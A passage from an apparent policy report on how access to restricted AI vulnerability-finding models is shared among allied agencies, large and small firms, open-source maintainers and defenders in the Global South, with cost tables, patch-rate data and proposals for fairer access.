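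Ferren's argument is weaker on leaks. He compares wide access to open-source software and bug bounties, which make systems safer even though they expose flaws. But a bug bounty pays people to report the flaws they find, while a criminal with a stolen account has good reason to hide them. Ferren also notes that unauthorised users had reportedly already reached restricted models. Wider access still seems right for national cyber agencies, which are few and easy to identify, but this argument alone wouldn't justify opening the most dangerous tier to every security team in an allied country.

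Any rule that gives access only to allied states can also harm those states, because they share software with the countries it excludes. If hospitals in Belgium and Brazil run the same record system, excluding a Brazilian team that might have found a flaw in it makes the Belgian hospital slightly less safe. A strict rule would still harm non-aligned and lower-income states most.

Allies also have reason to doubt that their access will last. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the June directive showed the danger of relying on American models. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by SC Media UK, contrasted the directive with ordinary export controls, which usually set out restrictions in advance so that companies can plan. Agencies had no chance to plan for the June directive. A security team that rebuilds its work around a model and then loses access may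 be worse off than if it had kept its old tools and the staff who knew how to use them.

One response is to build a domestic substitute, as some in South Korea want to do with a Korean security model. A weaker model could be worth having if nobody abroad can switch it off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American model finds 90 of every 100 serious flaws and a domestic one finds 60. If the American model is unavailable for one month a year, it still finds 82.5 on average, and the domestic model does better only if the American one is unavailable for more than four months. But averages matter less if the outage comes during a major attack, so a domestic model makes more sense as a backup than as a replacement. A domestic model would also weaken American control, because a US developer can't monitor or suspend users of another developer's model.

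Alliance membership is most useful for deciding which applications to read first, since an allied agency's identity and legal position are quicker to check. It shouldn't decide the outcome, because an agency's record of reporting flaws, its separation from offensive units and the laws that could force it to share access are more directly related to the risks. Anthropic and the US government could publish the countries whose agencies may apply and state who makes the final decision.

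They could also promise approved agencies notice before withdrawing a model, except in an emergency. In that case, the agency could fall back on an older model, as Cisco and Dragos did in June when they kept Mythos Preview.

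## How large incumbents and small organisations fare

In April, ICBA (2026), the association of US community banks, described Project Glasswing as an initiative that "brings together large corporations". Hospitals had a similar complaint. The chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, "Healthcare systems need to be at the table". The partners that Anthropic and OpenAI named that month fit the complaint well, but they are a small and unrepresentative sample of everyone with access.

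### Who the named partners are

The count below covers the partners Anthropic named on April 7 and those in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published on April 16. It excludes Anthropic itself, government testing bodies and firms OpenAI named only as recipients of credits. "Large" means at least 1,000 employees, and an organisation's home country is where it has its headquarters.

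| | Glasswing | OpenAI's program | Combined, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named partners | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Large | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Smaller | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Technology companies | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Banks and asset managers | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Security specialists | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Open-source foundations | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Based in the United States | 11 | 17 | 23 |

The three smaller organisations are the Linux Foundation, the phone security company iVerify, and SpecterOps, which tests clients' defences. Five companies appear on both lists: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Neither list includes a hospital, a utility or a community bank.

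The count excludes Fairwind because Google's announcement shows some partner logos but does not list the 650 or more members.

Most participants in the other two programs are also unnamed. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, and Anthropic declined to name the new ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The sizes of roughly 190 members are therefore unknown, and large organisations could make up from 5 percent to more than 99 percent of the membership. OpenAI named 17 partners when its program was growing to hundreds of teams.

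The few other Glasswing members that journalists have identified are also large. ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* lists Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, and Tearsheet reported an invitation to Fifth Third, a big regional bank. But reporters follow big banks closely, and few would notice if a 40-person maker of hospital software joined. Developers also have a reason to advertise their most famous partners. OpenAI described the firms it named as "already world-renowned for enterprise security leadership", a description that would fit few small companies.

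OpenAI's announcement also named four smaller security companies, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, as the first recipients of its $10 million in credits. Counting them would raise the smaller organisations' share from 13 percent to 26 percent.

Large firms were not guaranteed early access. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said "everyone is trying to gain access" but thought it right to limit access for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quoted the Federal Reserve's vice chair as saying that banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access.

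### Why large firms have an advantage

Large firms could have an advantage in getting access because programs select applicants by reach, because credentials take money and time to obtain, or because developers already know these firms as customers. Comparing two hypothetical applicants helps separate these causes. One is a 30-person company whose software runs in 3,000 hospitals, and the other is a regional bank with 5,000 employees.

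Selecting defenders by reach favours a company whose software is used in 3,000 hospitals, since a flaw in its code could affect patients in all of them. A small hospital that uses the software would rank lower. This criterion therefore mainly disadvantages organisations that serve few people, and some of the vendors it favours are small.

Existing customer relationships favour the bank. Flynn described Fairwind's members as Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners, and applicants have to go through a Google Cloud account team. The bank may speak to its account manager every week. The software company might rent its servers from Amazon, or from Google online without ever dealing with a salesperson. It could easily open a Google Cloud account, but as a new customer it would have no one inside Google to argue for its application.

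This advantage recurs with every new model. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Fairwind members got first access to Gemini 4 Argon at the start of October and to its successor at the end of the month. A company that joined in November would have missed both head starts, but it could still have used CodeMender, because Google lets any Cloud customer run it with public models.

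Access at Anthropic depends more on the type of account than on personal contact. In August, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 scans to Enterprise customers, so a small company on the cheaper Team plan could not get them. Team customers still have to open an Enterprise or developer account to apply for Red Team Access, the tier for authorised attacks.

### What credentials cost

Most small organisations need no credential, because Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, doesn't require one. A community bank that wants to analyse malware might only have to buy a few hardware login keys and change how its software connects to the model.

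Red Team Access costs more. The example below compares a ten-person testing firm with a bank with a 40-person red team. It uses assumed, round-number prices because actual fees vary by country and supplier, and it counts staff time at $75 an hour.

| Cost | Testing firm, smaller-firm route | Testing firm, CVE credit | Large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two certification courses and exams | $4,000 | $0 | $0, already certified |
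| Study time, 200 hours each | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Finding and reporting a flaw, 80 hours | $0 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Background checks | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0, already done |
| Company devices and network controls | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0, already in place |
| Two hardware keys per person | $1,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Paperwork | $3,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| **Total** | **$44,000** | **$16,000** | **$19,000** |

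If the firm has annual revenue of $2 million, the smaller-firm route costs 2.2 percent of that revenue. A bank with revenue of $20 billion pays $19,000, which is less than 0.0001 percent. The bank pays so little because regulators, shareholders and customers already expect most of what Anthropic requests. For example, a listed bank already has to write an annual report, and Anthropic accepts the report's cybersecurity section as proof of a security program.

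Credentials add little to the disadvantage of an experienced small firm, but they can be expensive for a new one. Many testing firms already employ two certified testers, which would cut the cost of the smaller-firm route to $10,000, and a CVE credit has no fee.

Time is often the bigger problem. The bank could collect its evidence in a few weeks, but a tester who studies ten hours a week would need 20 weeks to reach 200 hours, and could then fail the exam. A SOC 2 Type II audit commonly covers three to twelve months. The smaller-firm route also requires a year of registration, which money cannot shorten. A firm registered in June 2026 would have to wait until June 2027, by which time Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos.

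### Selling security work done with the models

A security firm may get access for itself and still be unable to use it for clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product the firm provides to them. An officer of the firm must sign off on each application, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the program.

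| Type of offering | What the customer can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open at the Defense Access level only |
| Unconstrained product | Prompt the model, or otherwise use it more freely | Not yet accepted |

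These rules favour companies with many employees over companies that mainly sell software. A consultancy with 50 penetration testers can get Red Team Access, apply to run a managed service, and have its testers check each report. A start-up might build a tool that attacks a customer's own website every night and lists the weaknesses. The start-up could not get the tool approved as a constrained product, because penetration testing needs Red Team Access. It could offer the tool as a managed service, but people would have to review the results. With 500 customers and monthly reports that each took two hours to check, it would need more than six full-time reviewers.

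Anthropic has a good safety reason for the restriction. It has not verified the customers of an unconstrained product, so a criminal could subscribe and get through the vendor what Anthropic would have refused directly. Anthropic seems to offer a partial way round the restriction by letting customers of a platform built on Claude apply for their own Defense or Red Team Access and use it on that platform. Anthropic can then still check whoever prompts the model, but a start-up with 500 customers might have to persuade each of them to apply.

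Established vendors face the same written rules, but some had a head start. In August, Anthropic was already working with its security partners to build Mythos 5 into their products, and other vendors could register their interest. Anthropic did not publish the application process for external use until October. Large vendors also have more staff to run managed services and more customers to sell them to.

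Better models threaten the established vendors too. Shares in seven security companies fell 5 to 11 percent after news of Mythos leaked in March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Investors worried that customers would need fewer traditional security products. Within about three weeks, Anthropic or OpenAI had named three of the seven, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, as partners. Early access gave these companies time to build the models into their products before smaller rivals could, though this doesn't show that either developer meant to protect them.

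Anthropic has also admitted less famous vendors to its verification program, and they advertise their approval. ArmorCode announced its approval in August, when the program covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. SecurityBrief US linked such announcements to competition among vendors to show that AI makes their findings more accurate. Secure.com included a map of approved firms in its own announcement, *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*. Customers could easily mistake approval for a judgement of product quality, which Anthropic does not assess when it admits a firm for internal use.

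Escape shows the difference between access for research and access for a product. The company describes offensive security tools as "the whole platform", while its chief technology officer says the program gives Escape access for its research work. A vendor can use research access to improve a product before release, but it needs the separate approval if the product itself calls the model with reduced safeguards each time a customer uses it.

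### Whether protection reaches small organisations

Many small organisations would gain little from using these models themselves. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Reuters, in the article carried by ARY News, that his team spent "a solid entire weekend" working out how to use Mythos before looking for any bugs. A rural hospital with two IT workers could not spare them for that work. ProSight, a banking association, quoted a credit official at a Midwestern community bank who expected small banks to handle the threat differently from the biggest ones, which "have their own systems and resources".

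Anthropic argued in August that the fastest way to help such defenders was to put Mythos into the security tools they already use. ICBA told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that many community banks will get AI this way, inside a supplier's existing product, without choosing the model or knowing much about how it works.

The most important supplier is often the core provider, which runs the software for a bank's accounts and payments. Community banks have only a few to choose from, according to the American Fintech Council, a trade group quoted in American Banker's *Banks say core provider power needs to be checked*. Giving a handful of core providers access could therefore indirectly help protect thousands of banks. But a bank has little leverage if its provider lacks access or patches slowly, because it has few alternatives and moving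 every account to one of them is expensive and risky.

Senator Elizabeth Warren described the same dependence as a danger in a June letter to the Treasury secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She noted that outside suppliers were responsible for 30 percent of data breaches across all industries in 2025, and that nearly all major financial institutions share many of the same critical services. She complained that the Treasury had "merely convened a meeting with big bank CEOs" about Mythos and asked Anthropic for access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had lost almost a third of its staff. It scans banks' internet-facing systems for weaknesses, the kind of public service that small banks depend on more than JPMorgan does.

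The clearest sign that giving vendors access can help small organisations is the critical flaw that a Gemini model found in widely used hospital software. But none of the three developers appears to have published how many small banks, hospitals or utilities have received a fix from a restricted model. Vendors could supply much of this information. For example, a maker of hospital software could report what share of its customers with fewer than 100 beds had installed a critical patch after 30 days. If the share was 90 percent, giving the vendor access would be working well, but if it was 20 percent, the hospitals would need engineers to install patches more than they needed another scan for flaws.

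In July, Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned electricity companies, told S&P Global that patches have to arrive as quickly as AI finds the flaws. A managed service could do the work for a utility, but the required staff review makes it harder to offer cheaply. Constrained products need less labour per customer, so they are probably the better way to reach thousands of small organisations.

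The US government has also promised help. President Trump's June order told agencies to make security tools, including restricted models "where appropriate", available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate scanning for flaws and distributing patches. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reported that community bankers had worried about protecting themselves while large banks got an early look at Mythos, and that their association, ICBA, welcomed the order. The headline overstates the order, which tells agencies to facilitate access but gives no bank a right to it. ICBA was more cautious at a Senate hearing, where it said only that it hoped for "equitable access", according to Independent Banker's *ICBA offering community bank AI perspective at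 Senate hearing*.

### What the October rules answered

The developers mainly reply that they started with large partners and meant to extend access to everyone else later. OpenAI said in April that its program should reach smaller teams with limited security resources, and that its first partners would help it build the checks needed for wider access. Anthropic acted on a similar promise in October, when it opened Defense Access to individuals and small organisations and aimed to make decisions within two days.

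Some of the spring complaints have better answers than others.

| Complaint in spring 2026 | What the October rules changed | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing was for large corporations that Anthropic invited | Small organisations and individuals can apply | Yes, for Defense Access |
| Big banks saw Mythos first | Community banks can apply, and new models come to every tier | For future models |
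| Hospitals were not at the table | Hospitals can apply, but have no promised role in shaping the program | Partly |
| Small institutions lack the resources of large ones | Approval brings no staff or money | No |
| Outsiders cannot tell who has access | Anthropic published the requirements, but not a full list of members | Partly |

Anthropic has a two-day target for decisions, but it has not published approval rates for large and small applicants, or how many small organisations have applied. If it approved 95 percent of large applicants and 60 percent of small ones within two days, the program would meet its target and still favour large firms. The current delays in Red Team reviews also hurt small firms more, because a ten-person testing firm could lose a contract while it waits, whereas a bank would keep paying its red team.

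The rules also cannot undo the head start that early members gained in the six months between Glasswing's launch and the October change. A large bank that joined in April had that time to search its systems, train staff and build tools around the model, while a community bank approved in October was only starting. Anthropic's promise to include new models in every tier should prevent another such gap, provided all three tiers get each new model at the same time.

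Price still separates the two banks. On Anthropic's cheapest paid plan, subscribers can use Mythos only by buying usage credits on top of the subscription. The more expensive individual plans let subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable together. An approved researcher can run out of Mythos halfway through a scan and have to buy credits or finish with another model.

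## How open-source maintainers fare

An open-source maintainer may manage a library, which is code that other programs use for one job, such as opening image files. The library can end up in phones, hospital systems and bank servers without the maintainer dealing with the companies that make them. Such a maintainer has a wider reach than many banks but may have no employer, registered business, security certificate or budget. Some maintainers also use pseudonyms.

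A hypothetical maintainer known online as "tern" has spent nine years on an image library that 40,000 other projects use. Tern has a day job in a school, works on the library about five hours a week, and has never given its users a legal name.

### Identity checks and pseudonyms

As an individual, tern can apply only for Defense Access, which requires a paid plan and an identity check. The check would reveal tern's legal name to Anthropic and its verification contractor, though not to the public. Some maintainers will accept that, but even a small chance of a leak could be too much for those who use a pseudonym because of a stalker, an employer that might claim the code, or a government that dislikes encryption software.

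Tern's record is also hard to use as evidence. Anthropic needs the name on the record to match the one on the passport, but tern made nine years of public bug fixes under the name "tern", which is not the passport name. Even a matching name would prove little, because anyone can enter any name and email address into the software that records code changes.

A developer could instead test whether tern controls the library by sending tern a one-time code to publish in the project's online repository. This would show that tern runs the project without revealing who tern is.

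The XZ Utils case is the best argument against relying on proof that an applicant controls a project. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on that compression library for about two years, became a maintainer, and hid a backdoor in it that was discovered in 2024. Jia Tan would have passed the test. A passport check might have deterred a lone criminal, but an intelligence service could have supplied a passport. A sensible compromise would be to give pseudonymous maintainers reports about their own library, which reveal much less than free use of the model, and to require a legal identity for broader access.

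### How access opened during 2026

In February, Anthropic opened a preview of its code-scanning tool to business customers and invited open-source maintainers to apply for free, expedited access. Two months later the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, became a launch partner in Project Glasswing. Anthropic let about 40 additional organisations in the program scan open-source code as well as their own. A maintainer without access to Mythos could therefore receive findings from someone who had it.

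Money also went mainly through foundations. Anthropic gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two security initiatives connected with the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. AWS separately announced a $12.5 million pool for Alpha-Omega, funded by AWS, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The pool pays for tools, automation and training to help projects keep up with reports of flaws found by AI models.

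On August 21, Anthropic launched the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund. It supports three kinds of work: patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. The fund gives Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers, starting with a few large pilot grants. Tern could benefit if one of those organisations fixed the image library. But the credits pay for computing, so they would not cover a day off from the school for tern to review the fix.

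Individual maintainers became eligible for Defense Access in October. The same week, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects with its strongest models and emails the results. Until then, Anthropic had relied mainly on outside security firms to check findings before reporting them. By October it had more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities and had reviewed only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). OSS Scanner sends unreviewed reports to projects that agree to receive them.

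The unchecked reports seem to be good. Penetration testers examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version, across 48 projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong. The test is weaker evidence about minor findings. Anthropic also warns that reports can exaggerate severity or misunderstand what a project is meant to protect against.

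OpenAI invited teams with a record of finding and fixing open-source flaws to apply for its $10 million in credits. In June it started Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects deal with bugs (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). A month later it published the code of its Codex Security command-line tool but kept the scanner restricted (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*). Tern could read and change the published tool, but would still need OpenAI's permission to scan anything with it.

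OpenAI also runs an application scheme for maintainers called Codex for Open Source. The form has fields for a first and last name, a ChatGPT account's email address and a GitHub username, according to oss-signal's *Codex for Open Source Form Answers* (2026), a page of draft answers for one small project. Typing a name is less demanding than photographing a passport, but tern would still have to give a name.

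Google's help for maintainers consists mostly of tools. In the Linux Foundation announcement of the $12.5 million, Google promised to put its capabilities "into the hands of maintainers". It mentioned OSS-Fuzz, a free service that feeds programs unexpected input until they crash, and two AI systems, Big Sleep and CodeMender. According to *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026), CodeMender checks that a flaw is real by attacking a copy of the software in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment that the customer runs. Fairwind has no published route for individual maintainers.

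### The Bitcoin developers' appeal

In August, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, organised and published an open letter asking AI companies to give vetted open-source defenders early access to their strongest models. More than 40 Bitcoin and digital-asset organisations backed it, according to WorldPing's *Over 40 Crypto Firms Sound the Alarm on AI’s Security Divide*.

*У хакеров — ИИ последнего поколения, у защитников — модели попроще* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of how open-source maintainers fare. It describes a letter complaining that the big laboratories and their partners sometimes get new capabilities months before anyone else, while the developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, often get no early access. Safeguards on public models also blocked legitimate security work, so developers used weaker models that they could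 download and run themselves.

The signatories wanted permanent access programs that included small nonprofits and independent developers as well as large companies and governments. They also asked for enough computing power for long automated analyses, a safe way to work on unpublished code, and direct contact with the laboratories' security teams.

Bitcoin developers have a strong case that flaws in their software could do serious harm. The network holds more than $1 trillion in value, and a flaw in a wallet or cryptographic library can cost people money directly, usually with no bank to reverse the payment. The letter's evidence of attacks is weaker. The institute said several maintainers had independently reported sophisticated AI-assisted attacks that small teams struggled to handle, possibly including some by foreign adversaries. But the institute is an advocacy group summarizing private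 reports, so its account can't show how common such attacks are.

Neither Antipov nor WorldPing reports that any laboratory answered the letter. Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund a week after Antipov's article but did not mention the letter in its announcement.

By December, independent developers had got part of what the signatories requested. They could apply for Defense Access and use Mythos, but an individual had to pay for the computing or get support from someone else. Work on unpublished code remained awkward, because Anthropic exempts some organisations from its data storage but not individuals. A wallet developer who has just found an unpatched flaw may not want the details stored on Anthropic's servers.

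Defense Access addresses the complaint about refusals better than the complaint about timing. A maintainer whose application is still pending when comparable models become public gets no head start.

### Three ways to reach one maintainer

A developer can give a maintainer access directly, work through a foundation, or run the scans itself.

| Design | Whom it reaches | Who controls the findings | Whom it misses |
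|---|---|---|---|
| Individual access, such as Defense Access | Maintainers who can show ID and pay for a plan | The maintainer | People who need to stay anonymous or have no time to learn the tool |
| Access through a foundation, such as Apache | Projects that belong to a participating foundation | The project, once the foundation passes them on | Independent projects |
| Scanning by the laboratory, such as OSS Scanner | Established projects that many people depend on | The laboratory until it reports them, then mostly the project | New projects, most copies of existing projects, and teams already behind on reports |

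**Individual access** gives tern the most control. If tern accepts the identity check, buys a plan and gets approval, tern can ask the model about any part of the library, confirm that a flaw is real, and tell nobody until a fix is ready. But tern has to do all the work. At five hours a week, learning to run good scans could take a month before tern fixes anything.

If tern refuses the identity check, Anthropic's public models can still review the library's code, but they may refuse to test whether a suspected flaw is exploitable.

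**Access through a foundation** spares maintainers much of that work. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes the clearest example, in which two foundation teams scanned 230 repositories with Mythos 5 in three days in August. First, 75 project committees wrote threat models, which state what a project protects, whom it trusts and which risks its users must handle themselves. The foundation's security team then checked each threat model against the code.

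Scanning with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scanning without one, because the AI did less work rediscovering deliberate design choices. Projects could also discard findings that fell outside their threat models. The foundation sent sensitive findings privately to each affected project, many with a draft patch, and the project decided what to fix and when. The foundation ranked reports by practical urgency, noting that a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches is not the first thing "a volunteer should spend a Saturday on".

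If tern's library belonged to such a foundation, this would probably be the best of the three designs. Tern would write a threat model and receive findings without opening an account with Anthropic. The foundation could vouch for tern without passing on a legal name, whether it knew that name from a licence agreement or knew tern only through years of work.

But tern's library doesn't belong to a foundation. Joining one can mean changing how a project makes decisions, finding more maintainers and moving its code, which is a lot to ask in return for a scan. Foundations could scan important non-member projects, with the maintainer's consent. Otherwise, a program that works only through foundations will favour well-organised projects over one-person libraries that may need the help more.

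Scanning by the laboratory suits tern, who uses a pseudonym, better than individual access does, because Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* bases eligibility on the project rather than the maintainer's credentials. It considers how many people and other projects depend on the code, how exposed the code is to network attack, how old it is and how often it changes. A core maintainer applies by submitting a proposed change to a public GitHub repository. A library that 40,000 projects use and that opens files from strangers should have a good chance of being accepted.

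Tern can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as untrusted, how to rate severity and what kind of patch would help. It can also pause or leave the service. Pogorelec also reports that unchecked findings carry no 90-day deadline for public disclosure. If Anthropic later confirms a finding through its ordinary process, a 90-day period may start when it tells the maintainer.

Before Anthropic sends a report, only Anthropic knows what it has found. It listed 37,966 possible vulnerabilities on November 2. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376, and it had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers, which left about 28,000 that nobody outside the company had checked. Many may be duplicates or mistakes. If one is a serious flaw in tern's library, tern doesn't know about it, and an attacker with a good model might find it first.

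Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later verify what it knew and when. This makes delays easier to detect but does not shorten them. The security company VulnCheck examined the published list when Anthropic had reported less than a tenth of its findings, and counted 18 flaws that were already patched when Anthropic told the maintainer.

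Anthropic recommends OSS Scanner for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. If tern has fallen behind on these, it would be better off receiving only the ordinary reports that people have checked.

### Whether maintainers need time more than tools

A common objection to giving maintainers more access is that they already receive more reports than they can handle. The table compares Anthropic's own counts on two dates. The May figures come from a copy of the Anthropic dashboard, except for the number of projects, which Openwall (2026) quotes.

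| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (91% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94% of reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (91% of reported) | 3,635 (71% of reported) |
| Patched | 97 (6% of reported) | 629 (12% of reported) |
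| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

These numbers strongly support the objection. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent 3,491 more reports and maintainers patched 532, a ratio of more than six to one. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if no more arrived. The falling share of reports acknowledged also suggests that maintainers are struggling to respond to them. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

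The comparison has some flaws. The May counts cover one model and the November counts cover several. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company had also removed many duplicate reports by November, so the true increase in reports may be larger than the table shows. Patches lag behind reports, and maintainers will never patch some reported bugs because they don't consider them dangerous.

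Maintainers also seem to fix the worst flaws first. Anthropic estimated in May that they had patched 75 of 530 high or critical flaws, or 14 percent. That leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 reports, about 2 percent. The overall patch rate therefore makes the danger look somewhat worse than it is, though most of the serious flaws were still unpatched.

Projects had received an average of about 7.5 reports each by November. If tern received that many and each took four hours to check and fix, the work would take 30 hours. At five hours a week, tern could do nothing else for the library for six weeks. Some projects received many more reports. The published records alone include at least a dozen entries each for wolfSSL, an encryption library, and FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program.

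Refusing access wouldn't stop the reports, because other people can scan tern's code without asking. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* reports that the public CVE catalogue had added 88,601 flaws by October 29, up 125 percent on the same date in 2025, and that mostly unpaid volunteers handle the open-source share. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds legal pressure. Its reporting duties, which were due to begin on September 11 (The Next Web, 2026), fall mainly on manufacturers, but a manufacturer that uses tern's library will want quick answers from tern.

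Good tools can save time, which weakens the objection. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that early AI reports had been "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. An engineer can immediately check a report that includes a working exploit. OpenSSL is one of the best-known open-source projects, so a lone volunteer may not find the reports as easy to handle. If better reports and draft patches cut tern's work from four hours per flaw to two, the six-week queue would shrink to three.

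Paid time would help about as much as better reports. One extra eight-hour day would raise tern's hours from five to 13 a week, enough to clear the original queue in just over two weeks. With both, clearing the queue could take little more than a week.

Paying for the fixes would be a modest expense for these companies. Suppose each of the 4,458 open reports needed 20 hours of skilled work at $75 an hour, a generous estimate if many are minor. Resolving them all would cost about $6.7 million, less than a fifth of the value of the credits in the Defender Advantage Fund. Money alone can't solve the problem, because often only one or two people know a library well enough to change it safely. A fund for maintainers should therefore first offer to pay those people for their time, and let a foundation handle the payment if they want to keep their names private.

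## How defenders in the Global South fare

Ten days after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that three Indian financial technology companies, One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs, were pressing Anthropic to let them test their own systems with Mythos. India has an unusually full public record of such requests. It is also better placed than most of the Global South, because it has a large software industry and is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to industry estimates cited in Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026). Smaller and poorer countries probably have a harder time getting access.

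### Who is known to have access

The Financial Times list of countries that gained Glasswing partners in June included India but no country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. All 23 partners that Anthropic and OpenAI named in April were American. Rolfe reports in *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity AI Access to Major UK Banks* that when OpenAI later gave several large British banks its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, it extended the offer to selected institutions in Europe, Canada and Japan.

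These lists are incomplete, so a Brazilian bank or a Kenyan telephone company could be among the unnamed members of Glasswing or Fairwind. Anthropic also said in June that most of its new members provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own, so a hospital in Lagos may benefit if its software supplier has access.

In late May, the Indian software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) still had no access to Mythos. They were using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to search for flaws, according to The Star's *Indian government, tech firms running tests for Mythos threat* (2026). Infosys was trying to patch Finacle, its widely used banking software.

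After the June expansion, the Indian Express named four government bodies that had received access or were in line for it, according to a summary by the exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi, *Project Glasswing: India's Cybersecurity Agencies to Get Access to Anthropic's Powerful AI*. The four were CERT-In (the national incident response team), the agency that protects critical infrastructure, the cybercrime centre I4C, and a platform run by the telecommunications department. CERT-In and the infrastructure agency wanted to search banking and power systems for flaws.

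Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos* put the number of Indian organisations with access in single digits. Even nine would be less than 5 percent of Glasswing's roughly 200 members, while India has about 17 percent of the world's people.

Days later, the US directive suspended foreign access to Mythos 5, as The Wire reported. Some Glasswing partners kept the older Mythos Preview, but it is unclear whether the Indian ones did. Before the month ended, the United States assured India of continued access to advanced AI, according to the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). Yet in early July, Gupta reported that only the original Glasswing participants could use Mythos 5 and that India was still seeking access. The June reports therefore don't establish that any Indian agency has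 used Mythos 5. Indian organisations have been able to apply to the Cyber Verification Program since October, but Anthropic has not published approvals by country.

In early November, CERT-In and I4C warned that hackers were already using AI agents to break into the systems of Indian financial firms, including fintech companies and non-bank lenders, and exploit payment platforms (Hindustan Times, *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers*, 2026). Later that month, CERT-In reported similar fraud at technology companies that support government payments (IANS, *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors*, 2026).

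Mythos would not have stopped every theft. Some attackers changed business records or approvals so that a working payment system sent them the money. A code scan might find the vulnerability they used to get in, but detecting a falsified approval is a different task.

### Countries where an application can't start

Defenders in unsupported countries may be unable to open the account they need to apply for access. Anthropic requires paying users to be physically in a supported location and to have a phone number from one (*I am outside of Claude.ai's supported locations*). OpenAI blocks customers who use a payment method from outside its supported countries and territories (*ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*). OpenAI also warns that people who connect from an unsupported region may keep seeing errors after they return home.

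These rules can also affect people who live elsewhere. An incident responder who flies to an unsupported country to help a hospital during an attack could lose access to the model on arrival.

Google's rules are less restrictive. On its Gemini developer page, Google suggests that people outside the listed countries try its cloud platform instead. Fairwind applicants have to go through Google Cloud anyway, so being in an unlisted country might not rule them out.

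US sanctions prohibit most business with Iran, Cuba and North Korea. Where sanctions don't apply, a developer that leaves out a country has usually made that decision itself, perhaps because the expected revenue would not cover the legal work. The developer could make an exception for the national incident response team without opening its service to the public. That team could then search for flaws in the software used by the country's hospitals, banks and power stations. The developer would need to review only one team per country, and many of these teams have counterparts abroad who can confirm their identity.

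### A state electricity company applies

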